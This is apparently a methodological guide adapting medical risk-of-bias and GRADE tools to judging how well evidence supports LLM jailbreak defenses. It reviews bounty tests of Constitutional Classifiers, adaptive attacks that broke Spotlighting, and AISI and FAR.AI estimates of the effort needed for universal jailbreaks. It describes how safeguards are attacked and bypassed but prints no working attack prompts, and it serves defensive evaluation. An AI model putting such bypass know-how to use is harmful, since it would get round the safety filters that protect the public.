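*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) has 16 questions for judging how well a model's developers built it and another 18 for judging whether its reported performance is believable. A model can do well on one set and badly on the other, and the same is true of jailbreak defenses. A high risk of bias in a defense's evaluation means that readers can't rely on the reported success rate, but the defense itself may be good.

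### What carries over to jailbreak studies

Randomization is mostly unnecessary in tests of defenses. Clinical trials need it because the patients who get a drug and those who get a placebo are different people, whereas a tester can send the same attack to the same model with the defense on and off. Randomization does matter when people do the attacking, because they learn as they go, and someone who has just beaten the undefended model brings that practice to the defended one. Organizers should therefore randomize which version each person attacks first and keep attackers from knowing which one they face, as Nasr and colleagues did in their competition.

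Outcome measurement carries over from clinical trials almost unchanged, except that a judge rates the model's answers instead of a doctor assessing patients. A judge who knows that the defense was on may be more likely to rate a borderline answer as harmless. Selective reporting also carries over, and is probably a bigger problem here because few teams publish a plan before they start testing. Missing data concerns how testers handled excluded attempts, such as counting crashed runs as failed attacks.

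Confounding appears whenever a team compares defenses across different models or periods. PROBAST+AI adds a question about data leakage, which occurs when material used to build a model also appears in the test. For example, a filter trained on a public collection of jailbreaks will look excellent when its developers test it on the same collection.

QUADAS-3 and PROBAST+AI also rate applicability, meaning how well a study matches the reviewers' question, separately from bias. Reviewers of jailbreak defenses often need this distinction, because a study can measure a filter's performance without bias but on a model that is no longer used.

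It also helps to write down the ideal test. For a filter on a public chatbot, skilled outsiders who know how the filter works might attack the released version for several months, for prize money. Similar people would attack the same chatbot without the filter. Judges would read every answer without knowing which version produced it, and the organizers would publish every attempt and the share of harmless requests that the filter blocked. No real study will match this, but two raters who have agreed on it are more likely to notice the same shortcomings.

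Much of the remaining content comes from machine learning, where researchers learned these lessons before chatbots existed. In 2019, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues published a checklist for evaluating defenses against manipulated inputs, mostly images. They told researchers to state which attacker they assumed, to attack their own defense adaptively, and to report how well the defended model performs when nobody is attacking it. In 2020, Florian Tramèr and colleagues showed that developers' own adaptive attacks can miss weaknesses, by breaking thirteen defenses that had already been tested this way. Carlini and Tramèr also worked on the October 2025 re-tests.

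### A tool for defense studies

The tool below covers studies that report how well a defense works. As in PROBAST+AI, a "yes" to any question suggests a low risk of bias.

| Domain | Signalling questions |
|---|---|
| 1. Attacker | Did the attackers design or tune their attacks against this defense? Did they include skilled people or a strong automated search? Have the same attackers, or the same methods, beaten an undefended model or a defense known to be weak? |
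| 2. Budget and stopping point | Could the attackers revise their approach after a refusal, on a budget that a serious attacker could afford? Did they carry on until new successes had become rare? |
| 3. Requests | Did the authors keep the test's requests and attacks out of the data they used to train and tune the defense? Would the conclusion survive the removal of any single request? |
| 4. Judge | Did the judge work independently of the defense and apply the same rule with the defense on and off? Did people check a sample of its decisions, including the attacks it counted as failures? |
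| 5. Comparison | Did the undefended model face the same attacks on the same budget? If the study ranks defenses, did the rivals run with the settings their own developers recommend? |
| 6. Reporting | Do the authors give results for every attack they ran, including attempts they excluded? Do they give the share of harmless requests refused, for the same version that they attacked? |
| 7. Interests | Did people with no stake in the defense carry out the attacks or judge the results? Were they free to publish what they found? |

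The proposed rating for a domain is low if all answers are "yes" or "probably yes", high if the answer to the first question is "no" or "probably no", and some concerns otherwise. Raters can change the proposed rating if they give a written reason. The overall judgment is the worst domain rating.

"No information" needs careful handling because so many papers leave out the budget or the judge. *Machine Learning Prediction Models for Preeclampsia*, a review of models for a dangerous complication of pregnancy, kept an older version of PROBAST partly because its reviewers expected ratings from the new version to mostly reflect what older studies had failed to report. A review of jailbreak defenses can keep the stricter questions if it marks each rating as "problem found" or "not reported". Developers can resolve a "not reported" rating by sending the missing details when reviewers email them.

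Unlike RoB 2, the tool has a separate domain for conflicts of interest. A company that sells a defense gains from a low attack success rate and can influence it through many small choices, such as which requests to use and when to stop. A conflict of interest is a reason to look harder for bias, but it does not itself distort a result, so the tool caps this domain at "some concerns". Without the cap, every test by a developer would be rated high risk, and the rating would give developers no reason to test carefully.

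Higgins and colleagues tell users not to add domains to RoB 2. People had often added them to its predecessor, as Cochrane's *Assessing risk of bias (RoB) in randomized trials* notes in a list of complaints. A team that builds a tool like this one should give it its own name and version number so that nobody mistakes its ratings for RoB 2 ratings.

### Three versions of Constitutional Classifiers

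Constitutional Classifiers are filters that Anthropic trains on examples a language model writes from a list of permitted and forbidden topics. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, designed them to stop universal jailbreaks. A universal jailbreak is a single approach that gets detailed answers to nearly all the harmful questions in a field, in this case chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The evidence covers several systems with similar names, which shows why raters should judge one result at a time.

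The first system was a prototype that Anthropic invited 405 people to attack, of whom about 183 were active. Anthropic told them how the system was built and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that made it answer ten forbidden questions. In more than 3,000 hours, they submitted 113 reports, none of which showed the system answering all ten questions with even half the detail of a model without safeguards. However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chatbot, which was too much for a commercial product.

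The second system in the same paper was practical, raising refusals by only 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000. It blocked over 95% of a fixed set of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the same model without the classifiers. But no person tried to break this system, and it covered only chemical weapons. When the researchers applied the improved method to the prototype's wider range of weapons, the resulting system refused about 1.74% of traffic.

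The third, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), came a year later and combined a first check on all traffic, which used little compute, with a more thorough check on anything that looked suspicious. People attacked this system for over 1,700 hours, and none found a jailbreak that got it to answer all eight target questions in as much detail as an undefended model would. The system refused 0.05% of real traffic.

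The table gives the tool's rating of the main result for each system. The last column covers a static test of Spotlighting, the prompt-based defense that the re-tests broke.

| Domain | Prototype, attacked by people (2025) | Practical system, fixed attacks (2025) | Later system, attacked by people (2026) | Spotlighting, static test (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Low | High | Low | High |
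| Budget and stopping point | Some concerns | High | Some concerns | High |
| Requests | Some concerns | Some concerns | Some concerns | Low |
| Judge | Some concerns | Some concerns | Some concerns | Some concerns |
| Comparison | Some concerns (changed from high) | Low | Some concerns | Low |
| Reporting | Low | Low | Some concerns | High |
| Interests | Some concerns | Some concerns | Some concerns | Low |
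| Overall | Some concerns | High | Some concerns | High |

The prototype's test was strong on attackers, who were numerous, informed and paid. Its stopping point was weaker, because participants earned their money once an answer reached half the detail of an unrestricted one and had little reason to go further. The choice of questions is also a concern, because a "universal" jailbreak had to work on all ten, so one very resistant question was enough to prevent it. The hardest question was jailbroken in only 4 reports and the easiest in over 30.

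The judge was a language model that awarded points for expected details. Sharma and colleagues found that the most successful participants mostly exploited this scoring, for example with very long answers that collected more points. The flaw therefore probably made the defense look weaker than it was. RoB 2 lets raters record the likely direction of a bias, which matters here because it makes the finding that nobody succeeded more believable.

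The proposed rating for the comparison is "high" because nobody attacked the same model without classifiers under the same rules. Raters can reasonably change it to "some concerns" because Sharma and colleagues replayed a tenth of the attack prompts against the model with and without the classifiers. They found that 14% succeeded against the model with safety training alone, and 0.5% succeeded when both classifiers were added.

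One report did appear to contain answers to everything. The researchers traced it to a software fault that let up to 128 tokens (short pieces of text) through after a classifier had flagged the answer, and they did not count it as a failure of the classifiers. Because they disclosed this, the risk of bias in the reporting domain stays low. Reviewers assessing whether the whole product is safe should still record it as a break, since a real attacker would not care which component had failed.

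The practical system is rated at high risk of bias because of the attacker and the budget. Its test set did include some attacks aimed at earlier, similar systems, which is better than using only old public prompts, but nobody could adjust an attack after seeing it fail. There may also be some leakage. The researchers held out 5,681 attempts that used techniques absent from the training data, but they also set the classifiers' thresholds to catch as many attacks as possible in their jailbreak dataset. A reviewer should ask whether that dataset included the held-out attempts, since this isn't clear.

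The best figures in the 2025 paper come from two different systems. One withstood 3,000 hours of attack, and the other produced 0.38% more refusals. The later system is the first of the three for which people attacked the same version that had the low refusal rate, so its result is the most useful to someone choosing a defense.

### Doubts about the later system

Cunningham and colleagues also attacked their company's previous generation of classifiers again, in a version set to refuse about 0.1% of a public sample of conversations. Attackers found four jailbreaks that answered every target question at half the detail of an undefended model, after an average of 27 hours each. Attackers had found none in the much stricter 2025 prototype. The lower refusal rate may explain the difference, or the attackers may have improved. Either way, the prototype's result did not hold for a version that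 people could use.

A bounty can also miss universal jailbreaks. For an intermediate design, no bounty participant answered all the questions in full detail, but experts outside the program found universal jailbreaks with substantial effort and automated tools. Reviewers should therefore ask whether such experts also attacked the final system, and treat a rating of "some concerns" as close to "high" until they know.

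Reviewers should also check what counts as success. In some places the paper counts a jailbreak as universal if it gets half the detail an undefended model would give, but the abstract's claim about the final system uses a stricter standard, detail comparable to an undefended model's. That claim alone doesn't rule out a jailbreak that gets half the detail on all eight questions.

Moons and colleagues distinguish bias from imprecision. Cunningham and colleagues report 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against an older generation of classifiers and 2 in 226,000 against a new type, about half the rate. This comparison is imprecise, because if both were equally weak and each vulnerability arose independently, chance alone would favor the new type by at least this much about a quarter of the time. The comparison may also be confounded, because the two systems guarded different models.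 Cunningham and colleagues think this made little difference, since earlier work had found that robustness depends mainly on the classifiers.

All of them work at Anthropic, and so do nearly all of the 2025 team. The company wrote the questions, built the judge and decided which reports to exclude. Paying outsiders to attack the defense reduces this risk of bias but doesn't remove it. However, the two papers disclose the 44% refusal rate, the software fault and the experts' successes, even though these didn't help sell the product.

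### A static test and a re-test of the same defense

Nasr and colleagues tested Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching with the ready-made attacks from AgentDojo, a public benchmark, before attacking Spotlighting adaptively. The ready-made attacks had success rates as low as 1%. Many developers would have stopped there and published this as evidence that the defenses work, but Nasr and colleagues did not.

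The figure is rated at high risk of bias mainly because the attacks were not adapted to the defense. The risk in the reporting domain is also high if someone quotes the 1% alone, since it is the lowest of several figures and the same kind of attack succeeded far more often on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The requests are fine because Spotlighting involves no training, so there was no training data to leak. The comparison is also fine because the undefended models faced the same attacks.

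When the same researchers let their search adapt to the defense, the success rate rose above 95%. Studies that report breaking a defense need a different tool, because mistakes in them tend to make the defense look worse than it is. The last column of this table shows such a tool applied to the re-test of Spotlighting.

| Domain | Signalling questions | Re-test of Spotlighting |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the defense | Did the attackers use the developers' own code and settings, or ask them to check the copy? Did the copy stop the attacks that the original had stopped? | Some concerns: the researchers built their own version, which stopped most static attacks on some models but barely helped on Gemini 2.5 Pro |
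| Access | Do the authors state what the attackers could see and how many queries they made? Could a real attacker get the same? | Low: the search needed no view of the model's internals |
| Judge | Did people check the outputs that counted as successes? Did a success require real harm and not just the absence of a refusal? | Low: the researchers checked the successful attacks by hand |
| Reporting | Do the authors report the requests on which they failed? Do they name the defenses they could not break? | Low for this defense, high for any ranking of defenses |
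| Interests | Are the authors free of any stake in a rival defense or in selling protection? | Some concerns: many work for companies that sell models, and some had helped to develop a rival defense |

The access domain is mostly about applicability. An attacker with a full copy of the model's internals may achieve an accurately measured success rate of 100% that means little for a hosted product. Reviewers should keep such a result and state which users it concerns. A weak copy of the defense, by contrast, biases the result and can be hard to detect. Running the old static attacks first is a good check, because a faithful copy should stop roughly what the original stopped.

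The overall rating is "some concerns", the rating of the worst domain. Raters could reasonably change this to "low" for the claim that Spotlighting fails against an adaptive attacker. Higgins and colleagues advise raising concerns only about problems large enough to affect the conclusion, and correcting any plausible fault in the copy would not bring the 95% attack success rate down to a safe level. People also produced 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting in the competition.

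The risk-of-bias rating is different when a study's results are used to rank defenses. Nasr and colleagues matched their attack to each defense and followed each original paper's own test procedure. They warn that the numbers "are not necessarily comparable across defenses". Their study was not designed to show that a defense beaten 71% of the time is better than one beaten 96% of the time.

Reviewers should also consider who gains from attack studies. Security companies sell protection against the attacks they publish, and academics win attention by breaking a well-known defense. These interests are opposed to a developer's, so a review that questions only developers will be biased in favor of attack studies.

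### Weak attacks that satisfy the checklist

A team could answer "yes" to almost every question in the defense tool and still run a weak attack. It might tune the attack to the defense, allow it many queries, use a careful judge and report everything, yet choose a method that was unlikely to work. Tramèr and colleagues showed that this happens by breaking thirteen defenses whose developers had seriously tried adaptive attacks.

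Suppose one team's adaptive attacks on a defense succeed 10% of the time and another team's succeed 95%, because the second team chose a better method. Both teams could truthfully call their attacks adaptive, but anyone who read only the first study would think the defense was strong.

The third question in the attacker domain is meant to catch this. Medical laboratories run a sample known to contain a disease alongside patients' samples, and discard the whole batch if the test misses it. Attackers can similarly test their method on a defense that others have already broken, such as MetaSecAlign or circuit breakers. If the method fails there, its failure against a new defense is weak evidence that the new defense works. The bounty for the later Constitutional Classifiers passes this check, because similar bounties had found serious vulnerabilities in the earlier versions.

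An attack that works well on old defenses may be badly suited to a new one, so a control can't catch everything. At least one rater should therefore have experience breaking defenses. Before seeing the results, that rater writes down the broad class of attack that looks most promising against the design. If the study didn't include an attack of that class but feasibly could have, the attacker domain can't be rated low risk. This relies on expert opinion, which a checklist is supposed to limit, but the opinion is at least recorded before the results can influence it.

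Even then, a low risk of bias means only that the test fairly measured the defense against the attackers who took part, not that the defense is robust against others.

### How well raters agree

Trained raters often disagree when they use RoB 2. Researchers measure agreement with a statistic called kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and negative for less than that. Minozzi, Cinquini and colleagues (2020), in *The revised Cochrane risk of bias tool for randomized trials (RoB 2)*, had four raters assess one outcome in each of 70 trials. Kappa for the overall judgment was 0.16, only slightly better than chance.

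Raters agreed most on randomization (0.45), the domain least useful for jailbreak studies. They agreed less on missing data (0.22) and selective reporting (0.30), which also apply to jailbreak studies. There is no reason to expect a new tool to do better at first, especially as the raters attributed part of their difficulty to not knowing the trials' subject matter.

Written instructions seem to help. In a second study, *Reliability of the revised Cochrane risk-of-bias tool for randomised trials (RoB2)* (Minozzi, Dwan and colleagues, 2022), four raters assessed 16 trials for a review of cannabis treatments for multiple sclerosis. On the first five trials, their kappa was −0.15. They then wrote a guide to answering each of the tool's questions for this review. With the guide, kappa rose to 0.11 on the same five trials and was 0.42 on the other eleven. The average time per trial fell from 168.5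 minutes to 41.

The practice trials and the guide took about 40 hours. There was no comparison group of raters without the guide, so some of the improvement may have come from experience or from easier trials. But in a review that runs for years, the time saved could be enough to justify this work. The workload estimate for a living review allowed each person two hours per study for both extraction and appraisal. Appraisal fits within that limit at 41 minutes but not at 168.5 minutes.

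Kappa also protects a team from being misled by raw agreement. Suppose two raters assess 40 results, agree on 32 of them (80%), and each rate 32 of the 40 as high risk. By chance alone they would agree 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), so

$$\kappa = \frac{0.80 - 0.68}{1 - 0.68} \approx 0.38$$

This situation is likely in practice, because so many defense studies use only static attacks and will get the same rating.

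### Piloting the tool

QUADAS-3 went through four rounds of testing, which Tomlinson, Yang and colleagues describe in *Piloting QUADAS-3*. The developers first tried it on five papers, then ran a workshop with 16 people. Seven researchers thought aloud while using it, and seven review authors tried it in five real reviews. The users' comments led to clearer wording and to prompts within the domains.

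A small team can run a shorter version in a few weeks. Three or four people, including one experienced attacker, independently rate the same ten results. The set should include a static test, a bounty, a developer's own report and a study of a break. Each person then explains their answers aloud, which shows whether a disagreement comes from the wording of the question, missing details in the paper or a difference of opinion. The team uses these discussions to write its guide, with an example for every question. One entry might state how many queries "a serious attacker could afford" in the current year.

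The raters then assess ten new results. They count "yes" and "probably yes" as the same answer when they calculate kappa, following the advice for RoB 2. If agreement on a question stays near zero, they should reword or drop the question. With only ten results, kappa is very uncertain, so the team should keep calculating it as the review grows.

Agreement between raters doesn't prove that their ratings are right, since they can all make the same mistake. Another test is to have raters assess the original papers on the twelve defenses that Nasr and colleagues later re-tested, without knowing how each defense fared. A useful tool should flag most of the papers whose low attack success rates did not hold up. But all twelve defenses failed to some degree, so a tool that rated every paper as high risk would also pass. The test set therefore also needs defenses that have survived strong attacks,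 and there are few so far.

Once the review is running, two people should rate each new result independently and then resolve their disagreements through discussion. The guide will need changes as attacks improve, because an attack budget that looked generous one year may look trivial the next. The team gives each change a new version number and re-rates any older result whose rating could change under the new wording. Re-rating a few old results every year, without looking at the earlier answers, will show whether the raters have become stricter or more lenient.

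## Combining results into a verdict on each defense

After appraising the results for a defense, reviewers have to combine them into a conclusion that readers can act on. The weighted average that medical reviewers usually calculate can hide the result that matters most for a jailbreak defense.

### Average and worst case

Suppose researchers run five attacks on a defense, using the same 100 harmful requests each time. The attacks succeed on 2%, 1%, 3%, 0% and 94% of the requests, an average of 20%. That average is the expected success rate of an attacker who picks one of the five at random and tries no others. An attacker who is free to choose will use the fifth attack and succeed on 94%. Trying the other four on the remaining six requests could raise the total to as much as 100%.

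Weighting the average by the number of requests can make it even more misleading. Strong attacks often need expert time, so researchers tend to run them on fewer requests. If the four weak attacks had used 1,000 requests each and the strong one only 100, the weighted average would be about 4% (154 successes out of 4,100). A developer could also halve the simple average, from 20% to 10%, by adding five attacks that never work.

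The choice of summary can change which system looks safest. Xu and colleagues ran 13 attacks on ten models from 2023 to 2025. These are the four with the lowest averages:

| Model | Average ASR over 13 attacks | ASR of the most successful attack |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 16.8% | 68.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 23.2% | 79.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 23.6% | 64.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Max | 35.1% | 73.0% |

By average, o1-mini is the safest and Claude 3.7 Sonnet comes second. Against an attacker who picks the best of the 13 attacks, Gemini 2.0 Flash is the safest and Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the weakest of the four. (The paper's text puts Claude's average at about 17%, but the 13 rates in its table average 23.2%.)

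The highest rate can also mislead, because one of many attacks can score well by luck. If 20 attacks each have a true success rate of 2% and run on 100 requests, the best of them will score 5% or more about two-thirds of the time, though luck can't explain a rate as high as 94%. Reviewers should prefer a highest rate that the researchers confirmed on new requests.

### When an average is the right summary

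An average is useful when attackers don't pick the best method. For example, a company may want to know how often its chatbot gives harmful answers to people who copy prompts from the internet, or to programs that send the same prompts from thousands of accounts. In its 2026 system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI lists broad misuse by moderately skilled people with few resources as a separate concern from its catastrophic cyberattack scenarios.

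The weights in such an average should reflect how often people use each attack, not the size of each study. Suppose the four weak attacks make up 99.5% of the attempts on a chatbot protected by Training Method T and succeed 1.7% of the time overall, while the strong attack makes up the other 0.5%. The weighted rate is about 2.2%, or 216 harmful answers per 10,000 attempts. If someone then posts the strong attack on a popular forum and its share grows to half, the rate rises to 48% even though the defense hasn't changed. The average therefore needs a date, and reviewers need usage data to calculate it, which usually only the company has.

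### What breaks and failed attacks can prove

If a developer claims that a defense stops every attacker with a given budget, the claim covers attacks nobody has tried yet, and one credible break refutes it. A break is credible only if the attack works on the stated version, within the stated budget and access, and people have checked the output. A more modest claim takes a stronger counterexample to refute. For example, if the developer claims only that no attacker succeeds on more than 10% of requests, 94 successes in 100 requests would refute the claim, but two would not.

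No number of failed attacks can prove the general claim. They still count as evidence, and how much they count depends on how likely the attack was to succeed if the defense were weak. Suppose reviewers start out thinking there is a 50% chance that a defense is weak:

- A ready-made attack that beats only 10% of weak defenses fails. The chance that the defense is weak falls to 47%.
- Ten such attacks fail independently. The chance falls to 26%, though in practice public attacks resemble each other and the drop would be smaller.
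- One expert campaign that would beat 80% of weak defenses fails. The chance falls to 17% (0.5 × 0.2 / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5)).

A single serious attempt can therefore be better evidence than ten easy ones. But starting with a 50% chance that the defense is weak is generous to the defense, given how badly all twelve defenses did when Nasr and colleagues re-tested them. If reviewers start at 90%, the chance is still 64% after the failed expert campaign.

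### If every defense ends up broken

One objection to these rules is that reviewers will eventually mark every defense "broken", and the record will then not help anyone choose between them. The evidence partly supports this prediction. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that, by December 2025, it had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested.

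The record could give verdicts by class of attacker and by the effort a break takes. A company can plan around the difference between "broken by an expert in seven hours" and "broken by anyone in ten minutes". This only helps if the effort differs a lot between systems and testers can measure it reasonably well.

AISI measures how long its experts take to develop a universal jailbreak that gets answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. Universal jailbreaks matter more than single successes because serious misuse takes many steps. OpenAI says in its system card that a serious cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of turns, and argues that the attacker's effort rises exponentially with the number of turns if each needs its own jailbreak. That is only true if a refusal ends the attempt, for instance because the company bans the account. If the attacker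 can retry each turn freely and each try has a 20% chance of success, 50 turns take about 250 tries, and the effort rises only in proportion to the number of turns.

AISI's figures come from several sources. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by the head of AISI's red team, compared different harmful requests on the same model. The newest figure, which The Decoder reported in May 2026, is for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) also gives about six hours for what was then OpenAI's newest model. AISI listed no second edition of its trends report among its posts up to 26 October 2026.

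*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, uses a different measure. It estimates how much an attacker using FAR.AI's automated tools would have to spend to find an attack that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field.

| Tester and date | System | Harmful requests | Effort to find a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, December 2025 | Unnamed system | Biological misuse | 10 minutes |
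| AISI, December 2025 | Unnamed system released six months later | Biological misuse | Over 7 hours |
| AISI (Davies), December 2025 | One unnamed model | Biological misuse / other harmful content | 5 hours / 10 minutes |
| AISI, May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Cyberattacks | 6 hours |
| FAR.AI, July 2026 | Grok 4.5 | All fields tested / cyberattacks only | $58 / $24 |
| FAR.AI, July 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Chemical, biological and cyber misuse | Under $300 |
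| FAR.AI, July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | Chemical, biological and cyber misuse | None found; estimated at over $14,000 |

A gradual rise in effort over time can't explain these large differences, since FAR.AI tested its four models under identical conditions. The drop from seven hours for the earlier system to six for GPT-5.5 doesn't mean that safeguards got weaker, because one figure is for cyberattacks and the other for biology.

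Each of AISI's times comes from a single search, so chance plays a part. If two systems were equally hard to break, with the same chance of a break in every hour, there would be only about a 5% chance that one search took at least 40 times as long as the other. The gap between 10 minutes and 7 hours is therefore probably real. This fits with the experts using a publicly known weakness on the first system but having to develop a new attack for the second. But on the same assumption, one break after 7 hours is compatible with an average anywhere from 2 hours to more than 270. Reviewers should therefore record effort in broad bands, such as minutes, hours, days or weeks, and not rank a 7-hour system above a 6-hour one.

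AISI's experts also had advantages that most attackers lack. OpenAI said in September 2025 that the institute's access included unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the model with some guardrails removed, and the reasoning of the monitoring models. OpenAI also switched off some safeguards and enforcement so that testers could examine the parts separately. An outsider would probably need longer than AISI's experts did, and a novice much longer.

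The most serious problem with measuring the effort needed to break a defense is that it drops after the first break. Finding a jailbreak may take an expert seven hours, but anyone who has it can use it in minutes until the company fixes the flaw. New tools can also lower the effort. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, which may replace some expert hours with computing time. The record should therefore give the effort to find a break, the effort to repeat it, and whether anyone has confirmed a fix. OpenAI made several updates to GPT-5.5 after the six-hour break, but AISI couldn't verify the final version because of a configuration problem, so the updated version remains untested.

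FAR.AI writes that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol "held", but cautions that this does not certify them as safe and that its figures assume a low-effort attacker. For some models, an expert found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. GPT-5.6 Sol also looks much weaker on OpenAI's own set of cyber jailbreaks, where OpenAI reports that it refused 59% of requests, compared with 91.5% for the newer GPT-6 Astra. The 59% appears to count only refusals by the model itself, while FAR.AI tested the safeguards as a whole. Both results can be right, so a verdict has to specify whether it covers the model alone or the safeguards as a whole.

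Stating the effort an attack took answers the objection for readers who mainly worry about casual misuse, since $24 and $14,000 are far apart. It doesn't help much if the likely attacker is an expert with weeks to work. Against such an attacker, nearly every well-tested system is broken, and a strong defense helps by causing delay. AISI argues that this delay gives governments and companies time to prepare before dangerous capabilities become cheap and widely available.

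### Rating certainty with GRADE

A verdict also needs a rating of how much readers can trust it. Medical reviewers mostly use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), which rates all the evidence on one outcome together as high, moderate, low or very low certainty. Evidence from randomized trials starts at high. Reviewers then check for five kinds of problem, and lower the rating one level for a serious problem and two for a very serious one.

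*When and how to update systematic reviews* (Garner, Hopewell and colleagues, 2016) gives an example of what rating the certainty of evidence adds. A Cochrane review of iron supplements in places with malaria had found "no significant difference" between iron and a placebo, which could mean either that iron was safe or that the trials were too small to tell. After an update that used GRADE, the reviewers could conclude with high certainty that iron doesn't cause extra cases of malaria. Similarly, if nobody has found a break in a jailbreak defense, the defense may be robust, or it may not have been tested enough to tell.

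The five reasons for lowering a rating need new definitions for jailbreak defenses:

| Reason | In medicine | In a review of defenses |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Flaws in the trials probably distorted the results | The attacks were weak, the judge was unreliable, or the study has other flaws that the appraisal found |
| Inconsistency | Trials disagree and nobody can explain why | Attackers of the same class with similar budgets got very different results, for no known reason |
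| Indirectness | The patients, treatment or outcome differ from those in the question | The test used an older model, another version or setting of the defense, a different deployment, other kinds of harmful request, or an attacker with different access |
| Imprecision | Too few patients, so the range of plausible effects is wide | Too few requests, attackers or independent runs |
| Publication bias | Trials with unwelcome results are probably missing | Failed attacks are probably unpublished, or successful ones secret |

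Indirectness will probably lower more ratings than any other factor. Xu and colleagues tested five defenses on two small models released in 2023 and 2024. A company with a large model from 2026 can't assume that the results apply to its model, or that a more capable model will be safer. AISI found that capability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks in a public competition.

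The deployment matters just as much. A filter that works in a text chatbot may fail in an assistant that also reads files, and a company may run it at a looser setting to avoid blocking customers. The gap between 5 hours and 10 minutes on a single model shows that results for one kind of request can be a poor guide to another. Reviewers can lower the rating by one level for one important difference and by two for several. If the model and the deployment both differ, the result shouldn't count toward the verdict.

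The five reasons don't apply equally to good and bad verdicts. If one team credibly breaks a defense and another fails to, the results are inconsistent, but the defense is still broken. Unpublished failures don't change that either. The certainty of "broken" depends mostly on how well the attack study did in the appraisal and on whether the test matches the reader's situation. GRADE also lets reviewers raise a rating when an effect is very large, and a defense that failed on 94 of 100 requests would still count as broken even if the judge had made many mistakes.

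For a verdict of "held", all five reasons matter, but none of them covers the chance that someone will soon invent a better attack. A sensible rule is to cap "held" at moderate certainty whenever the attacker can adapt. The cap doesn't apply to attackers who only copy public prompts, because reviewers can test a defense against a large share of those prompts.

### A matrix of verdicts

A reader needs to see the verdicts for all classes of attacker together. The example below uses four classes, each able to do everything that the weaker ones can:

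- A copier uses public attacks without changing them.
- An automated attacker spends up to $10,000 on a program that learns from refusals.
- A skilled person works for up to 100 hours.
- An expert team works for up to six months and knows how the defense is built.

The protocol also sets a threshold, here 10% of harmful requests within the attacker's budget. It should be much lower for requests about weapons that could kill many people. Each cell then gets one of four labels:

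- "Broken" means that a credible attack succeeded on clearly more than 10% of requests.
- "Held" means that this class of attacker made at least one serious attempt, and that the upper confidence limit of every credible result is below 10%.
- "Unclear" means that tests exist but are too weak or too imprecise to decide.
- "UNTESTED" means that reviewers had found no usable test by the search date.

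Reviewers base the verdict on the best credible attack. For copiers, they can use an average instead if they also name the most successful attack. All the defenses and figures in this matrix are invented, and the verdicts cover a single type of harmful request.

| Defense | Copier | Automated attacker | Skilled person | Expert team | Search date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter F, version 1.2 | Held; moderate certainty (2 of 100 requests) | UNTESTED | Broken; high certainty (70 of 100 requests, 58 hours) | Broken; high certainty (inferred) | 1 December 2026 |
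| Training Method T | Held; low certainty (6 of 400 attempts) | Broken; high certainty (94 of 100 requests, $40) | Broken; high certainty (inferred) | Broken; high certainty (inferred) | 1 June 2026 |
| Layered System L | Held; high certainty (0 of 500 requests) | Held; moderate certainty (3 of 200 requests, $10,000) | Unclear; low certainty (6 of 50 requests) | UNTESTED | 1 December 2026 |

Filter F's result against copiers gets moderate certainty because it rests on one test of 100 requests, and the true failure rate could be as high as 7%. Training Method T's rating drops two levels because it was tested on an older model with the four weak attacks from the earlier example, and not with newer public attacks. Layered System L failed on 12% of a skilled person's requests, but the test had only 50 requests and the true rate could be from about 5% to 24%, so the verdict is "unclear".

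If a weaker attacker can break a defense, so can a stronger one. For example, if a $40 program beats Training Method T, an expert team can run the same program, so nobody needs to test that separately. A result of "held" against stronger attackers applies less reliably to weaker ones, because a large crowd of amateurs may find something that a few experts missed. Reviewers who infer "held" for weaker attackers should lower the certainty by one level.

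A skilled person broke Filter F, but it is still untested against automated attackers, because the person may have used judgment that a program lacks. Leaving the cell blank would be risky because readers could take a blank for good news, and software that ranks defenses by fewest breaks would put a defense released yesterday at the top. On a web page, untested cells should have their own color and pattern, and any ranking should leave them out. Verdicts of "held" should link to the attempts behind them and give the date of the latest attempt, because a search last week may have found nothing newer than a test from two years ago.

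Someone who runs a homework helper and expects mostly copied attacks could consider all three defenses, and might choose the one that refuses the fewest harmless questions. A company worried about biological weapons would need a separate matrix for requests about them. If its verdicts were the same, only Layered System L would be worth considering, and the company would have to pay for an expert test first.

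### Comparison with Security Cube

Xu and colleagues also object to judging defenses by a single number, and they propose a testing framework called Security Cube. It has seven measures for attacks, three for defenses and four for judges. The three for defenses are the percentage reduction in attack success, the effect on ordinary tasks, and the extra computation required.

Security Cube tested all five defenses against the same 13 attacks, so its results have no gaps and are easier to compare than those in a matrix built from other people's studies. It also measured delay and token use, which the matrix leaves out. Circuit breakers added 0.2 seconds of delay, while a defense that rewrites answers added about 30 seconds, which would rule it out for most chatbots. On one small model, the attack that used the most tokens used about 500 times as many as the one that used the fewest. Token use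 measures the computing effort behind an attack, much as AISI's expert hours measure the human effort. A living review could add both delay and token use to its entries.

But the framework doesn't group results by how determined the attacker is, and its conclusions rely on overall performance. The paper rates a filter that reads the model's internal activity as the most effective of the five defenses. On one of the two models, this filter reduced attack success by 88% on average, but by only 32% against an attack that works over several turns of conversation. That attack would still succeed on about half of the requests, so the matrix would mark the filter as broken on that model for anyone able to run the attack.

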